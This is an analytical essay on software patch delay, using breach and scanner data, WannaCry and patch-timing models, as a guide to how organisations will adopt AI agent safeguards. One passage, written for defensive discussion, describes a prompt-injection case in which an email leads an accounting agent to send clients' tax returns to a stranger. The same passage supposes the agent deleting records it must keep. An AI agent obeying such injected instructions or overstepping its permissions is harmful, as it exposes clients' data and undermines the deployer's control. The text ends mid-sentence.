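# Patch delay as a guide to how organisations will handle AI agent risk

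## Patches, AI agents and the comparison between them

Patch delay, or patch latency, is the time between a fix for a software flaw becoming available and an organisation installing it. It is often weeks or months, even when attackers are already using the flaw and a government agency has warned about it. Researchers have studied the life cycle of such flaws since at least 2000, so there is a long record of how organisations respond to a known danger with a known remedy.

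AI agents seem to put organisations in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, with limited step-by-step supervision. An organisation can make an agent safer by restricting what it can access or having staff approve its actions, but these measures cost money or slow work down. There are decades of data on how quickly organisations install patches, while agents are too new to have a comparable record. Someone who needs to predict how quickly a safeguard will spread, or wants to speed it up, might therefore start with patching.

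### Flaws, fixes and the lists that track them

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. *Vulnerabilities*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the formal definition, which covers harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of the weakness. Researchers often write a harmless exploit, called a proof of concept, to show a vendor (the company that makes the software) that the vulnerability is real.

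A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a security flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) uses the word more broadly, to include changes that fix ordinary bugs or add features. An organisation that wants only the security fix may have to accept other changes with it.

Publicly known flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that vendors, customers and security companies can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many flaws also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS, with bands from low to critical. The score reflects technical severity, as SecurityWeek reported when version 4.0 came out, and is a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit the flaw.

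The US cyber agency CISA runs a public list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three tests for including a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there must be a clear action for the affected organisation to take, usually installing a vendor's update. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even one on a honeypot (a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers), but a published proof of concept or a scan for vulnerable machines does not.

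The catalogue opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. Exactly five years later, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) counted 1,766 entries against 418,263 CVE records, or about one in 237. The true share of exploited flaws is higher, because CISA selects entries with the needs of US federal agencies in mind. After adding other catalogues and reported sightings, the paper found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 CVE numbers, still under 1%.

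A binding operational directive from CISA requires federal civilian agencies to act on the catalogue. The current directive, 26-04 of June 2026, makes KEV status one of four factors that set how urgent a patch is. The others are the system's exposure, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much damage a successful attack does (CISA, 2026).

### The interval that patch latency measures

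In the simplest history of a flaw, five things happen in this order:

1. Discovery: someone finds the flaw.
2. Disclosure: the public learns of it.
3. Patch: the vendor releases a fix.
4. Exploitation: attackers use the flaw.
5. Installation: an organisation applies the fix to its own systems.

Patch latency runs from the third event to the fifth. If the fix comes out on day 10 and the organisation installs it on day 70, the latency is 60 days, regardless of what happened before day 10 or whether an attack came in between. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy call this interval an organisation's "time of exposure". They could not calculate it from public records because each organisation has its own installation date and nobody publishes it. Measuring patch latency therefore requires observing the systems directly.

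The order of events can vary. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from a US centre that coordinates the handling of newly found flaws, treats the publication of an exploit and the first observed attack as separate events, either of which can happen without the other. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the public or the vendor knows about it, which is called a zero-day attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. Disclosure informs defenders and attackers at the same time, and what follows is partly a race between them.

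So patch latency is only a part of the time an organisation spends at risk. It leaves out the period before a fix exists, for which the organisation can hardly take the blame. It also counts as "open" some flaws that the organisation has dealt with in another way. Souppaya and Scarfone list four responses to a flaw:

- accept the risk;
- mitigate it, by patching or by shielding the system, for instance behind a firewall;
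- transfer some of it, for example to an insurer;
- avoid it by removing the software.

Only installing a patch or a newer version removes the flaw completely and keeps all the software's functions. But an unpatched machine that is cut off from the network is still much safer than one exposed to the internet.

The interval is close to zero when the vendor runs the software on its own servers and customers use it over the internet. CERT/CC points out that the vendor is then also the deployer, the party that puts the software into use, so it can apply a fix as soon as the fix is ready. When the software runs on a customer's own machines, the customer has to learn of the fix and then apply it.

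### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a real example of these intervals. WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and it carried ransomware, which locks a machine and demands payment. On 12 May it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, into the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The worm got in through a weakness in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. Microsoft had released a patch for that weakness on 14 March, according to *MS17-010* (2017), its support page for the update.

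| Event | Date for the flaw that WannaCry used |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Before 14 March 2017 |
| Disclosure | 14 March 2017 |
| Patch for Windows 7 | 14 March 2017 |
| Exploitation by the worm | 12 May 2017 |
| Installation | Different in each organisation; not before 12 May on the Windows 7 machines that the worm infected |

Patch latency for an infected Windows 7 machine was therefore at least 59 days. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts, which run hospitals and other local services, to apply the patch.

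The attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution and others because they shared data or systems with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The attack might have lasted longer if a security researcher had not found and activated a kill-switch in the worm that evening.

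The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Microsoft issued a patch for XP only after the attack, so those machines were exposed on 12 May although their patch latency had not begun. Some of the XP machines were scanners and other medical equipment that the trusts could not update themselves and had to leave to the manufacturer.

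The auditors noted that proper management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched. The centre also had little idea who had acted on its alerts, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and passed none, but it had no power to order a trust to fix its problems. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic IT security could have prevented. His statement appears in *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

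One disaster cannot show how common such delays are. Auditors investigated this one because it went badly, and nobody investigates an organisation that leaves a flaw open for two months without harm. The case does show that a large, well-informed public service could have a free patch and two explicit warnings and still have unpatched machines eight weeks later. Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, starts from the same puzzle of why organisations fail to patch after a warning even though patching is often in their own interest.

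### AI agents and their safeguards

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an agent to handle routine correspondence. The agent reads incoming email, saves attachments in the right client's folder and sends a reply, so it needs access to the mailbox and permission to open and change files. An email then arrives with an instruction meant for the agent, telling it to send every client's latest tax return to an address the sender supplies. The language model inside the agent receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's email as text of much the same kind, and it may follow the email's instructions instead of the firm's. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Things can also go wrong without an attacker, for example if the agent takes a request to tidy a folder as permission to delete records that the firm has to keep.

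The vendor here is the company that makes the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets what it may do, in this case the accountancy firm. An agent safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from the agent. The main ones would look like this at the firm:

- Narrower permissions: the agent may read email and draft replies but cannot send them, or it can open only the folder of the client it is dealing with.
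- Isolation: the agent runs in a separate environment, from which it cannot reach the payroll system or the rest of the network.
- Human approval: a member of staff confirms each outgoing message and each deletion.
- Monitoring: a person or a program watches the agent's actions and can stop it when, say, forty tax returns are about to leave the building.
- Vendor update: the vendor changes the model or the product so that it resists stray instructions better.

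The vendor update is the measure most like a patch. The other four are mostly up to the deployer, if the vendor's product allows them, and some make the agent less useful while they are in force.

### The inference from patches to agents

The argument that patch history predicts the handling of agent risk runs as follows.

1. The risk is known: the organisation has heard of it, or could easily find out.
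2. A remedy exists, and the organisation can get it.
3. The remedy costs the organisation something, in money, staff time or lost work.
4. Much of the harm that the remedy would prevent falls later, or on other people.
5. Software flaws meet these four conditions, and organisations have been slow to patch them.
6. Therefore, where an agent risk meets the same conditions, organisations will be slow to adopt the safeguard, as they are with patches.

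The fourth premise combines delayed harm with harm to others. Delayed harm is easy to put off thinking about, even for an organisation that will bear all of it. When one organisation's choice harms others, economists call that harm an externality. WannaCry caused both kinds. The trusts that put off patching in March suffered the consequences in May, and so did patients and some trusts that the worm never infected. At the accountancy firm, the harm would fall on the clients whose tax returns ended up with a stranger.

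Organisations described as slow in the conclusion may have good reason to delay patching. A new patch can break a working system, and waiting lets others try it first.

The first two premises need little argument for patches, at least for flaws in the KEV catalogue, because CISA lists a flaw only if someone has exploited it and there is a clear way to address it. Both need evidence for agents, because the accountancy firm may never have heard of prompt injection, and a safeguard that makes an accident less likely may not count as a remedy in the way that a patch does. The third premise is plausible for both, but it matters how large the cost is and whether the organisation incurs it once or every day. The fourth requires evidence of how much of the harm from agents the deployer would bear itself.

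The fifth premise needs the most support. It depends partly on how long flaws stay open and in what share of organisations, and partly on why organisations delay. If they delay because of the cost and because others bear the harm, they should delay agent safeguards for the same reasons. If they delay mainly because a patch means restarting a server that has to run all night, patching is a much weaker guide to how they will handle a setting that a manager can change in a minute.

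How similar the two cases must be also depends on how specific the conclusion is. A rough likeness is enough to expect some delay. Forecasting the delay in months requires the costs and risks to be of similar size too, which the five premises do not establish.

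## Measuring how long known flaws stay open

Published figures for how long organisations leave exploited flaws open range from nine days to almost six months. The figures come from three companies, which measured from different starting points, counted different units and studied different sets of machines. A forecaster who picks one figure without checking these differences could be wrong by a factor of almost twenty.

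### When the clock starts and stops

Patch latency begins when the vendor releases a fix, but few studies can start measuring there. Companies that scan networks usually start from the day their scanner first detects the flaw on a machine, or from the day CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. The listing can come long after the fix. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the cyber risk company Bitsight, found that the flaws CISA gave federal agencies six months to fix had typically been public for about two and a half years before CISA listed them. Measurements that start at the listing omit that time.

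The end point of the measurement can also vary. A flaw is closed on a single machine when someone patches it, but an organisation has closed it only after patching every affected machine, which may take much longer. A company that scans over the internet can tell only that the flaw is no longer visible, which also happens if the owner unplugs the machine or puts it behind a firewall.

Some flaws are still open when a study ends, so they have no closing date. Dropping them is the simplest option, but it skews the results because the slowest cases are the most likely to still be open. Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, dropped them in *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* on the grounds that open cases can skew the results.

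Survival analysis avoids this problem. Medical statisticians developed it to follow patients after a diagnosis, when some are still ill at the end of the study and others have moved away. An unresolved case counts as open for as long as researchers can observe it, then leaves the calculation. The resulting survival curve shows the share of flaws still open at each point after the starting date.

### An example with ten machines

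Suppose a company has ten machines with the same flaw and watches them for 90 days after the patch comes out. Staff patch seven of them, on days 3, 5, 6, 9, 14, 30 and 60. On day 20, an eighth machine goes to a branch office, where the company's scanner cannot reach it. The other two are still unpatched on day 90.

| Day | Event | Machines under observation just before | Estimated share still open afterwards |
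|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patch released | 10 | 100% |
| 3, 5, 6, 9, 14 | Staff patch one machine each day | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% |
| 20 | One machine leaves view | 5 | 50% |
| 30 | Staff patch one machine | 4 | 37.5% |
| 60 | Staff patch one machine | 3 | 25% |
| 90 | Observation ends | 2 | 25% |

Up to day 14, the share of machines still open is a simple count. By day 30 only four machines are under observation, so patching one of them cuts the open share by a quarter, to 50% × 3/4 = 37.5%. On day 60 one of the remaining three is patched, which cuts the share by a third, to 37.5% × 2/3 = 25%. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and Edwards used it for Bitsight's data. It assumes that the machine that left would have been patched at the same rate as the ones that stayed, which would be wrong if branch offices patch late.

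Counting only the closed cases makes patching look faster. The median of the seven patching dates is 9 days and the mean is 18. On the survival curve, it takes until day 14 for half the machines to be patched, and a quarter are still open on day 90. If staff patched the last two on day 400, the mean would rise from 18 to 103 days. The company as a whole has no closing date for the flaw because those two machines are still unpatched.

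The area under the curve is also useful because it measures how much opportunity attackers had. The company observed 327 machine-days of exposure by day 90, 180 of them from the two machines that nobody patched. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by the security company Qualys, applies the same measure to a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated some 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 36% of that exposure came before disclosure, when nobody could have patched. Another 44% came after day 23, when more than half of the machines had already been fixed.

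### What Verizon and Qualys found for 2025

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the US telecoms company Verizon, draws on scanner data from several security companies and covers KEV flaws in more than 13,000 organisations. If each flaw is counted once per organisation, the organisations had fully fixed 26% in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. They had patched another 58% on only some machines and 16% on none. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

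In the 26% figure, a flaw counts as fully fixed only when every affected machine has the patch, so an organisation that patches 990 machines out of 1,000 has not fully fixed it. If each machine independently had a 99% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with 100 affected machines would patch all of them only 37% of the time. The figure is also a snapshot, so a flaw that a scanner first found in December had little time to be fixed before the count.

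Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, up from 20% the year before, which made this the most common way in. Some of those attacks came before a patch existed, so faster patching would not have prevented all of them. Verizon had also started collecting more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have affected the trend. The 31% figure is still believable, because Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). In Mandiant's data, exploits had already been the most common way in for six years.

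Verizon based the survival curve on Qualys data, which covers about a billion records over four reporting years, each running from November to October. Each record, which Qualys calls an instance, is one flaw on one machine. The curve counts days from when CISA lists the flaw, and instances patched before then count as closed on day 0.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
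| Open at day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open at day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open at day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open at day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations got faster at patching until 2024, then slowed in 2025 to about their 2023 pace. The 9% of instances still open after a year amount to some 47 million, and few of them seem likely to be fixed soon, because the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. The true tail may be somewhat longer, since flaws that CISA listed late in a reporting year were observed for less time. The 2022 column is the least comparable because the catalogue had only just opened.

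Among instances that organisations did close, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days in both 2024 and 2025.

### Why the medians are 9, 43 and 175 days

Edwards found a median of 175 days for KEV flaws in 2023, compared with 621 days for flaws outside the catalogue. The three headline medians differ in almost every way.

| | Qualys: 9 days | Verizon: 43 days | Edwards: 175 days |
|---|---|---|---|
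| Clock starts | First detection by a scanner | First detection by a scanner | First sighting from the internet |
| Clock stops | One machine is patched | Every affected machine in the organisation is patched | The flaw is no longer visible at the organisation |
| Cases still open | Left out | Left out | Kept in |
| Sample | Machines that Qualys's customers scan | 10,597 companies in several vendors' scanner data | 1.4 million organisations, internet-facing systems only, 195 KEV flaws |

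Most of the gap between 9 and 43 days comes from whether the clock stops when a typical machine is patched or when the last one is. As in the ten-machine company, the last machine is patched later. Open cases matter less here, because only about 9% of instances in Qualys's data were still open in 2025, and including them would change the median by a few days at most.

Open cases matter much more for the gap between 43 and 175 days. Verizon's 43-day median covers only the 26% of flaws that organisations had fixed everywhere. A median that accounted for the rest would almost certainly be much longer.

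The samples also cover different kinds of machine. Laptops and desktops often install patches automatically, and Qualys found that their medians were consistently under 14 days in a set of 52 prominent flaws. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's network equipment and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software. Edwards mainly saw servers and network equipment, because a scan from outside rarely reaches the software on an employee's laptop. Bitsight's sample also includes organisations that have never bought a scanner, which may well be slower than those that have.

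The nine-day figure is a reasonable starting point for forecasting how long a typical machine stays unpatched in a company that already scans its network, provided the forecast also allows for machines that never get the patch. The 43-day figure is closer to the time a whole organisation takes to become safe, but it is still optimistic. None of the three measures starts at the patch's release, so all of them can miss part of the delay.

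Qualys and Bitsight both sell security products. Qualys concludes from its data that organisations should automate their patching, and it sells a system that does this. Qualys's counts are still the most detailed available, but its explanation of them needs to be checked separately.

### Whether a capacity limit explains the decline

One explanation for the patch delays in 2025 is that defenders worked as hard as ever but had more work than they could keep up with. Verizon proposes a milder version of this, which it calls the "patching capacity issue" hypothesis. The alternative is that organisations became less diligent. The cause matters for AI agents because delay from overwork should carry over only to safeguards that need the same staff's time, while indifference could delay nearly all of them.

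Slackness alone is a poor explanation for the data, because organisations did more patching as their workload grew. The median organisation had 16 different KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. In Qualys's records, organisations closed 480.2 million instances, 68% more than the year before, while the total number of instances grew by 78%. They also patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, a rise of 30%.

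A fixed limit does not fit well either. The number of instances rose by 145% in 2024, much more steeply than in 2025, yet the share still open fell at every point on the curve. Organisations may have had spare capacity in 2024 and used it up by 2025, but that would mean the limit moves and nobody can say in advance where it is.

Qualys cites the steady nine-day median as proof that the work did not slow down. That median leaves out open cases, so it would hold steady even if organisations kept up their pace on the easy machines and gave up on the hard ones. Mean time to closure fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, possibly for the same reason.

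The number of instances is also a poor measure of labour. A technician who sends a patch to 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances with perhaps an hour's work, while patching one hospital server may take a week of planning. Part of the growth in instances may come from wider scanning. Qualys says in its main report that covering more organisations helped drive the growth in closures, but in its appendix it attributes most of the larger backlog to more exposure in each organisation. If scanners began to reach neglected machines in 2025, the open share would rise even if nobody worked more slowly.

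The share of instances still open after a week rose by 8.1 percentage points in 2025 when measured from the KEV listing, but by only 1.9 points, from 58.3% to 60.2%, when measured from detection. Organisations were therefore nearly as quick as before in the first week after a scanner reported a flaw. More than half of the 8.1-point rise comes from a fall in the share of instances that organisations had patched before the listing, from 16.6% to 12.1%.

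In each of the four years, 58% to 63% of instances were still open a week after detection. Verizon suggests that this may be a "speed of light" for patching. But the first-week figure barely moved while the workload grew almost eightfold, which would be odd if workload determined it. Fixed procedures, such as testing a patch or waiting for the weekend to restart a server, would better explain that stability. The flat tail does not look like a queue either, because a queue gets shorter as people work through it.

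A heavier workload probably contributed to the decline in 2025, but the evidence does not establish a ceiling on how much organisations can fix. A better test would compare organisations whose list of flaws grew sharply with those whose list hardly changed, but the published figures pool all organisations together.

### The flaws that AI found in 2026

The number of newly found flaws has since grown much faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. By early November its public tally was 37,966 findings.

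The security company VulnCheck reviewed that tally in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and put them at about 0.5% of all those published that year. That share implies roughly 80,000 to 100,000 CVEs by early November, compared with the 48,172 that Qualys counted for all of 2025.

None of this can explain the decline in the Verizon and Qualys figures, which run no later than the end of 2025. It does offer a new test of the capacity argument. If organisations are at their limit, the share of KEV flaws still open after 28 days should be higher again in the 2026 data. The test may be weak because the KEV catalogue includes only exploited flaws, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on just two of the 442.

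Few of Anthropic's findings have been fixed so far. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the open-source projects. Fixes are also coming slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September, so the two months between the counts added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

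Dividing 217 by 37,966 would exaggerate the problem. Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer, because a person has to check each one first. In October Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by hand, and it called this step its bottleneck. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings that they had received and that were still considered valid. The ledger also covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same numbers, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without appearing in the ledger.

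Those delays come before patch latency begins. They show a shortage of people who can check reports and write patches, whereas Verizon and Qualys suspect a shortage among the organisations that install patches. AI may eventually relieve the first shortage. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading models write patches for six difficult flaws, but few of the patches worked fully. Many closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, and some changed how the program behaved.

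### Time to exploitation

A patch delay matters more the sooner attackers exploit the flaw. Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, meaning exploitation came a day before the patch on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Kutscher estimates −7 days for 2025.

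A negative average means that exploitation came before the patch often enough, or early enough, to outweigh the cases where it came after. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 2 days before and another 11 days after. The average is (−30 − 2 + 11) / 3 = −7 days. Prompt patching could not have prevented the first attacks on two of these flaws, but organisations had 11 days to patch the third before attacks began.

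Real data have the same mixture. Of 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant analysed, attackers used 97 before a patch existed and 41 only afterwards, as Help Net Security reported in *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attacks on those 41 were most likely to begin within a month of the patch, and nearly all began within six months. On the 2025 curve, about a third of instances are still open four weeks after the KEV listing, so many organisations are exposed when the first attacks tend to come.

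The average also covers only flaws that someone exploited, which are a small minority. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that its dates are partly estimates, because victims often give only the month or quarter of an attack, or no date at all. Some of the fall since 2018 may reflect investigators getting better at spotting early attacks. The first attack anywhere in the world rarely hits the organisation deciding whether to patch. Even a flaw that was exploited before the patch is worth closing, because other attackers start using it later.

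Organisations sometimes have time to fix a flaw before attackers use it, but don't fix it in time. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, but the average organisation in Qualys's data took 242 days to fix it.

Attackers also keep using old flaws. Verizon looked at 991 KEV flaws with attacks in the previous 12 months and found that attackers were using nearly half of them almost every day. Four-fifths of that group had received their CVE numbers before 2024. But the chance of another attack within the next 30 days falls by about half once a flaw has gone a month without one, by half again at three months, and by half once more at around nine months.

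## Calculating when it pays to wait

An organisation that waits a few weeks to install a patch gives attackers more time to use the flaw that the patch fixes, but it also avoids some faulty patches. Part of the delay that Qualys, Verizon and Bitsight measured may therefore be sensible.

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues tried to calculate the best day to patch. They described late patching as "actually not a failure, but a rational choice", and thought a calculation would help administrators more than another appeal to patch everything immediately.

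### Weighing a bad patch against a breach

Their model compares two expected costs on each day after the patch comes out:

- Patching = chance that the patch fails × cost of recovering from a failed patch + cost of installing it
- Not patching = chance of a breach × cost of a breach

The cost of patching falls with time, because the longer other people use a patch without trouble, the less likely it is to be faulty. The cost of not patching rises as more attackers learn of the flaw and get tools to exploit it. Beattie and colleagues advise patching on the first day when the cost of patching is no more than the cost of not patching. If installation costs almost nothing and a breach costs C times as much as a failed patch, that means patching once the chance of failure is no more than C times the chance of a breach.

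To estimate the chance of failure, they examined 136 entries in the CVE list from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 24 had no patch to assess. The other 112 had patches, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them, or about 18%. The median time before someone announced the fault in a patch was 17.5 days, but the mean was 64 days and the longest was 500. In 16 of the 20 cases the vendor released a corrected patch along with the announcement, so an organisation that had waited could usually install a good patch straight away.

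The chance of a breach was harder to estimate, because many victims never report an attack and nobody knows how many machines are vulnerable. Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to estimate it themselves or, if they couldn't, to patch after either 10 or 30 days, where the curve of discovered faults bends. This shortcut ignores the chance of a breach. The curve is also based on only 20 faulty patches, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that more data would have made their advice firmer.

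### Why the crossing point is the wrong day

The total risk of loss is the sum of the two costs, and it is lowest on the day when one falls exactly as fast as the other rises. Beattie and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the total is lowest on the day when the two cost curves cross, and that this is therefore the best day to patch. The curves can cross well before or well after the day when the total is lowest.

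An administrator deciding whether to wait another day should compare the small reduction in expected damage from a bad patch with the extra day's risk of a breach. The crossing rule also counts the risk from days already past, which shouldn't affect the decision because patching now cannot undo it.

Suppose recovery from a failed patch costs $10,000 and a breach costs $100,000. The chance of failure starts at 20/112 and falls with a time constant of 25 days, which means that 37% of it is left after 25 days and 14% after 50. Half of the faults then come to light in about 17 days, close to the median in the data. The daily risk, the chance per day that the unfixed flaw leads to a breach, stays constant. The expected loss from patching on day t is then:

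$10,000 × 0.179 × e^(−t/25) + $100,000 × daily risk × t

Installation is left out because the organisation pays for it on whichever day it patches, so it cannot affect the best day. (A safeguard that costs something every day would need a different calculation.) Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives:

best wait in days = 25 × ln(0.179 / (25 × 10 × daily risk))

The 10 is the ratio of the two costs. If the daily risk is above 0.179 / 250, or about 0.07%, the formula gives a negative number, so the organisation should patch at once.

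| Day of patching | Expected loss from a bad patch | Total loss at 0.01% daily risk | Total loss at 0.1% daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,786 | $1,786 | $1,786 |
| 11 | $1,150 | $1,260 | $2,250 |
| 30 | $538 | $838 | $3,538 |
| 38 | $391 | $771 | $4,191 |
| 49 | $252 | $742 | $5,152 |
| 90 | $49 | $949 | $9,049 |

At a daily risk of 0.01%, or about 3.6% over a year, the best wait is 49 days, but the crossing rule gives 38. This error costs only $29 because the total hardly changes around its minimum, and any wait from 30 to 75 days keeps it within $100 of that minimum. At a daily risk of 0.1%, or about 31% over a year, the best wait is zero, but the crossing rule gives 11 days, and following it raises the expected loss by a quarter.

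The formula can justify waiting several weeks to patch. It hardly justifies the instances in Qualys's data that were still open a year after CISA listed the flaw, because by then almost no faults in the patch would be left to discover.

### What faster attacks do to an old schedule

Each time the daily risk doubles, the best wait in the example gets 17 days shorter, from 49 days to 32, then 15, until it reaches zero. An organisation that chose a 30-day schedule when the risk was 0.01% made a reasonable choice, with an expected loss of $838. If the risk rises tenfold and the schedule stays the same, the expected loss is $3,538, twice that of patching immediately.

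The best time to patch depends on when attacks start as well as how many there are. Suppose nobody attacks a flaw for the first 20 days, after which the daily risk is 0.1%. Waiting those 20 days costs nothing, and patching on day 20 has an expected loss of $802, less than half the cost of patching on day 0. If attackers already have an exploit when the patch comes out, there is no such safe period and the organisation should patch on day 0. Mandiant's figures suggest that attackers often do have one by then for the flaws they exploit.

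But those flaws are a small minority, and waiting to patch most of the others carries very little risk. It is therefore hard to justify putting every patch on the same schedule. An organisation could wait weeks to install most patches and still install one the day its flaw appears in the KEV catalogue.

The risk of waiting also depends on where the machine is. Beattie and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers broke into deliberately vulnerable machines on the open internet within days. If such a machine lasts ten days on average, its daily risk is about 10%, more than a hundred times the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Those machines had flaws that had been public for months, so the figure is too high for a newly disclosed flaw, but it is still hard to reconcile with a general rule of waiting 10 or 30 days.

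### How often patches are faulty now

The 18% failure rate comes from patches that are now about 25 years old. More recent studies find lower rates, though they count different things.

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, looked at 25,113 flaws in open-source software and found 1,646 that had needed more than one patch. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of all the flaws) and introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5%). The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could find a second patch only if someone had linked it to the flaw's public record. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) cites an earlier estimate by Li and Paxson that 7% of fixes were incomplete and 5% were harmful.

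An incomplete fix is a much weaker reason to wait than a harmful one. It leaves the machine partly exposed, but no more than before, and the main cost is having to patch twice. The failure chance in the formula should therefore mostly reflect patches that break something. With the other assumptions unchanged, the example becomes:

| Chance that the patch breaks something | Best wait at 0.01% daily risk | Daily risk above which waiting never pays |
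|---|---|---|
| 17.9% | 49 days | 0.07% |
| 5% | 17 days | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 0 days | 0.002% |

Faults may also take longer to appear than the 25-day time constant implies. Beale studied the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where developers record which earlier change each fix repairs. Security fixes made from 2021 to 2025 had an average of 0.060 follow-up fixes within 180 days and 0.089 within two years. Among kernel fixes of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, the average was 0.024 after 30 days and 0.076 after two years. Waiting a month would therefore reveal only about a third of the faults found within two years, compared with 70% of faults in the example above. However, many of these follow-ups correct small errors that no user would have noticed, and a fault that crashes thousands of machines probably gets reported within days.

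The kernel figures changed in 2026, as AI tools came into wide use. Between May and September, fixes less than a month old received follow-ups at about half the 2025 rate, while the rate for fixes one to three years old roughly tripled. New fixes may have become more reliable, or their faults may have taken longer to find. Either way, a month's wait would have revealed less than before.

These rates are for single fixes, and many organisations install dozens at a time. If a monthly package contains 50 fixes and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one does is 22%, higher than the figure from 2002. The package also closes more flaws, so delaying it is riskier too.

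Microsoft released a faulty Windows security update on 13 January 2026 and a repaired version on 17 January. Microsoft's *Out-of-band update to address issues* (2026) recommended the repaired version to organisations that used the affected features and had not yet installed the original. A status page from Microsoft (2026) lists another fault from the same update, which could make programs freeze while saving files to cloud storage. An organisation that waited four days avoided the problems that the repaired version fixed, but remained exposed for four more days.

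### Regular and emergency patching

Installing patches in batches saves work, because staff can test and restart a system once for many patches. The cost of installation then affects timing, because a patch that cannot wait for the next batch needs its own round of testing and restarting. In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams simulated the choice between waiting and patching early for a military organisation and a financial firm. Each sets a regular patching cycle in advance and can install a patch early at a higher cost. Each tries to keep its data confidential and its systems available without overspending. The military organisation gives more weight to confidentiality than to availability, while the financial firm weights them equally.

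The simulation covers a year and distinguishes patches for client machines, such as office computers, from patches for the network. Client patches arrive often and each one matters little. Network patches arrive about six times a year and fix more serious flaws. If an emergency installation costs three times as much as a regular one, the best policies are:

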